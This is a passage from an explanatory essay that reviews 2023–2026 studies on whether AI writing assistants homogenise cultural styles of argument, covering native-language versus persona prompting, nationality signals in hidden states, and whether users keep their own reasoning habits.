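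Abdulhai and colleagues also examined reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to an AI conference, each with one review by a person and one that a detector classified as AI-generated. The AI reviews were more than twice as likely to discuss reproducibility, while people were 58% more likely to criticize a paper's clarity. These differences bear on reasoning because they concern what reviewers base their judgments on, and the paired reviews covered the same paper. But reviewers who break the conference's rules by using AI may have different priorities even when they write without it. The result also shows only that the considerations differed, not that there were fewer of them.

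### Other styles on request

If users can get another style of reasoning by asking for it, more uniform texts partly reflect users' choices. Simple requests clearly make some difference. Kim and colleagues got more varied arguments by asking for variety, and in Inoshita and colleagues' study, the depth of arguments became more or less varied depending on the instruction. Getting a style that belongs to a particular culture is harder. A user can try naming the culture in the prompt or writing the prompt in its language.

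Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, compared these two methods in August 2026. They took 600 questions from an English-language advice forum, about work, friends, relationships and family, and put them to eight models. In one version, the model received the question in one of twelve other languages and answered in that language, and the researchers translated the answer into English. In the other, the model received the English question and an instruction to answer as a native speaker of that language. In a separate test, the models had to choose one of three kinds of action:

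| Recommended action | English, no persona | English, native-speaker persona | Native language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront the person | 34.1% | 32.3% | 28.8% |
| Redirect (reframe, mediate, compromise) | 52.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% |
| Disengage | 13.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |

Using the native language lowered confrontation by 5.3 percentage points, while the persona lowered it by 1.8. Neither method changed most of the advice, so an Italian who asks in Italian will usually get the same recommendation as an American who asks in English.

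Persona answers contained more words for warmth and belonging, but focused less on the other person's feelings and gave fewer concrete steps. For example, one user complained that their boyfriend always says "I didn't mean to" when criticized. GPT-5.5's translated Korean answer included the hope that he wouldn't hear the feedback as an attack, while its English answer as a "native Korean speaker" included a demand that he take responsibility.

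Won and Hu had no answers from actual speakers to compare with either the persona or the native-language answer, so they rightly decline to call the persona a caricature or the native-language answer authentic. The questions also came from an English-language forum, so the dilemmas may be ones that English speakers tend to have. Translating the native-language answers into English may have altered their tone, so the choice of action is stronger evidence than the wording.

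Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, looked for signs of national styles inside a model. They had Gemma 3, a small model from Google, write 270 introductions to research articles as either a British or a Chinese academic, and recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it writes. A classifier identified the persona's nationality from the hidden states 96.8% of the time.

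A classifier that read only the words was right 37.1% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. This can happen when each British text closely resembles a Chinese one, because the classifier learns the label from one and applies it to the other. The full texts showed no significant differences in sentence structure or stance. For example, 6.6% of the British persona's sentences contained hedging, as did 8.3% of the Chinese persona's.

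Jackson and colleagues conclude that the model encodes different rhetorical patterns but doesn't express them clearly. The classifier's high accuracy may not establish this, because it shows only that the hidden states contain information, not that the model uses it. Every prompt named a nationality, so the hidden states could simply carry a trace of that instruction, even if the model can't write in the requested style.

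The researchers also examined the points in the text where the hidden states differed most between the personas. There, the British persona hedged more, which fits earlier comparisons of English and Chinese academic writing. It also used more boosters, although an earlier comparison of journal abstracts had found more boosters in the Chinese-medium journals. Typical words for the British persona included "supervisory" and "uncertainty", while those for the Chinese persona included "globalization" and "international". The Chinese persona's words look like subjects the model associates with Chinese academics, not how they argue. At least in this small model, the differences between the personas are better described as caricature, though only a faint one.

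In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (February 2026) tested how language affects the opinions LLMs express. They asked two American and two Chinese models, in both English and Chinese, whether they agreed with statements from an online debate site, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". They then scored the answers on six dimensions of national values developed by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede.

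Switching languages produced no significant change for most models and dimensions, and some changes were the opposite of what a country's culture scores would predict. China scores high on acceptance of unequal power, yet DeepSeek's answers were more egalitarian in Chinese (−0.43 on a scale from −2 to 2) than in English (−0.22). Google Translate produced the Chinese versions and no Chinese speaker checked them, so poor translation may account for some of these results.

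Negru and colleagues emphasize a different result, that American and Chinese models reflect the values of their home countries. But their comparison used only statements on which the two groups of models had disagreed, which exaggerated the contrast. With all the statements included, DeepSeek resembled the American models on power. The study also scored which side a model took, not how it argued, so two models could disagree about internships and still present their arguments in the same order.

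Together, these studies suggest that naming a nationality does little to change the style, and that changing the language has a larger but still modest effect. They don't test asking for a structure by describing it, which is the request that matters most for argument structure. Someone who knows *ki-shō-ten-ketsu* can describe its four parts to an assistant and reject a bad imitation, but a person who writes that way out of habit, and has never needed a name for it, is less likely to ask for it.

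### When the assistant is gone

People may seem to lack a way of reasoning because nothing has prompted them to use it. Mercier reports that people without schooling solve simple abstract syllogisms almost perfectly once they accept the task's unusual rules, though psychologists once thought they couldn't. He also cites experiments in which Chinese and Korean children quickly began arguing fiercely with each other, however restrained they may have been with teachers. So if people choose a style less often, even with the assistant turned off, researchers also have to ask for that style directly before concluding that people have lost it.

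Styles of reasoning and writing can last. Peng and Nisbett asked Chinese graduate students about mothers and daughters, and the students still answered differently from Americans after several years in the United States. Uysal's Turkish writers wrote differently in Turkish and in English. Similarly, an assistant could give a person a new style for office email without replacing the one they use with friends.

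Abdulhai and colleagues' questionnaires offer a little evidence that heavy users retained a sense of their own voice. Compared with the control group, they felt that their essays were much less in their own voice and somewhat less creative. To notice the difference in voice, they must still have had some sense of their own, at least at the time. But they were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group was, so they may have had little reason to go back to writing alone.

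The experiment can't show whether the neutral essays changed anyone's mind, because participants weren't asked for their opinion about money and happiness before they began writing. The questionnaires covered AI, writing habits and satisfaction, and participants could comment on how well the essay reflected their views. Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the neutral essays failed to convey what people thought, but some writers may have been neutral from the start, and others may have adopted the position the model wrote for them.

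Maurice Jakesch and colleagues looked more directly for effects on the person, and reported in 2023 that writing with an opinionated model affects people's own views. But someone can change their position on an issue and still argue in the same way.

Abdulhai and colleagues also cite a 2025 longitudinal study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues that linked AI use in essay writing to reduced cognitive activity. Lower activity may mean that people put in less effort, which would matter for learning, but it doesn't show how many ways of arguing they have available. Yakura and colleagues first reported in 2024 that words ChatGPT uses often had spread into unscripted speech. This shows that a habit can outlast contact with the tool, though the finding is limited to vocabulary.

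All of this concerns people who mostly learned to argue before they had an assistant and have older habits to return to. Peng and Nisbett attribute part of the American pattern to schools that teach children to construct arguments and counterarguments. Children whose assistants supply both may get less practice constructing them, and a child in Japan may see the four-part pattern only in a textbook. These are conjectures, but they are a reason not to assume results from adults will hold for the next generation of writers.
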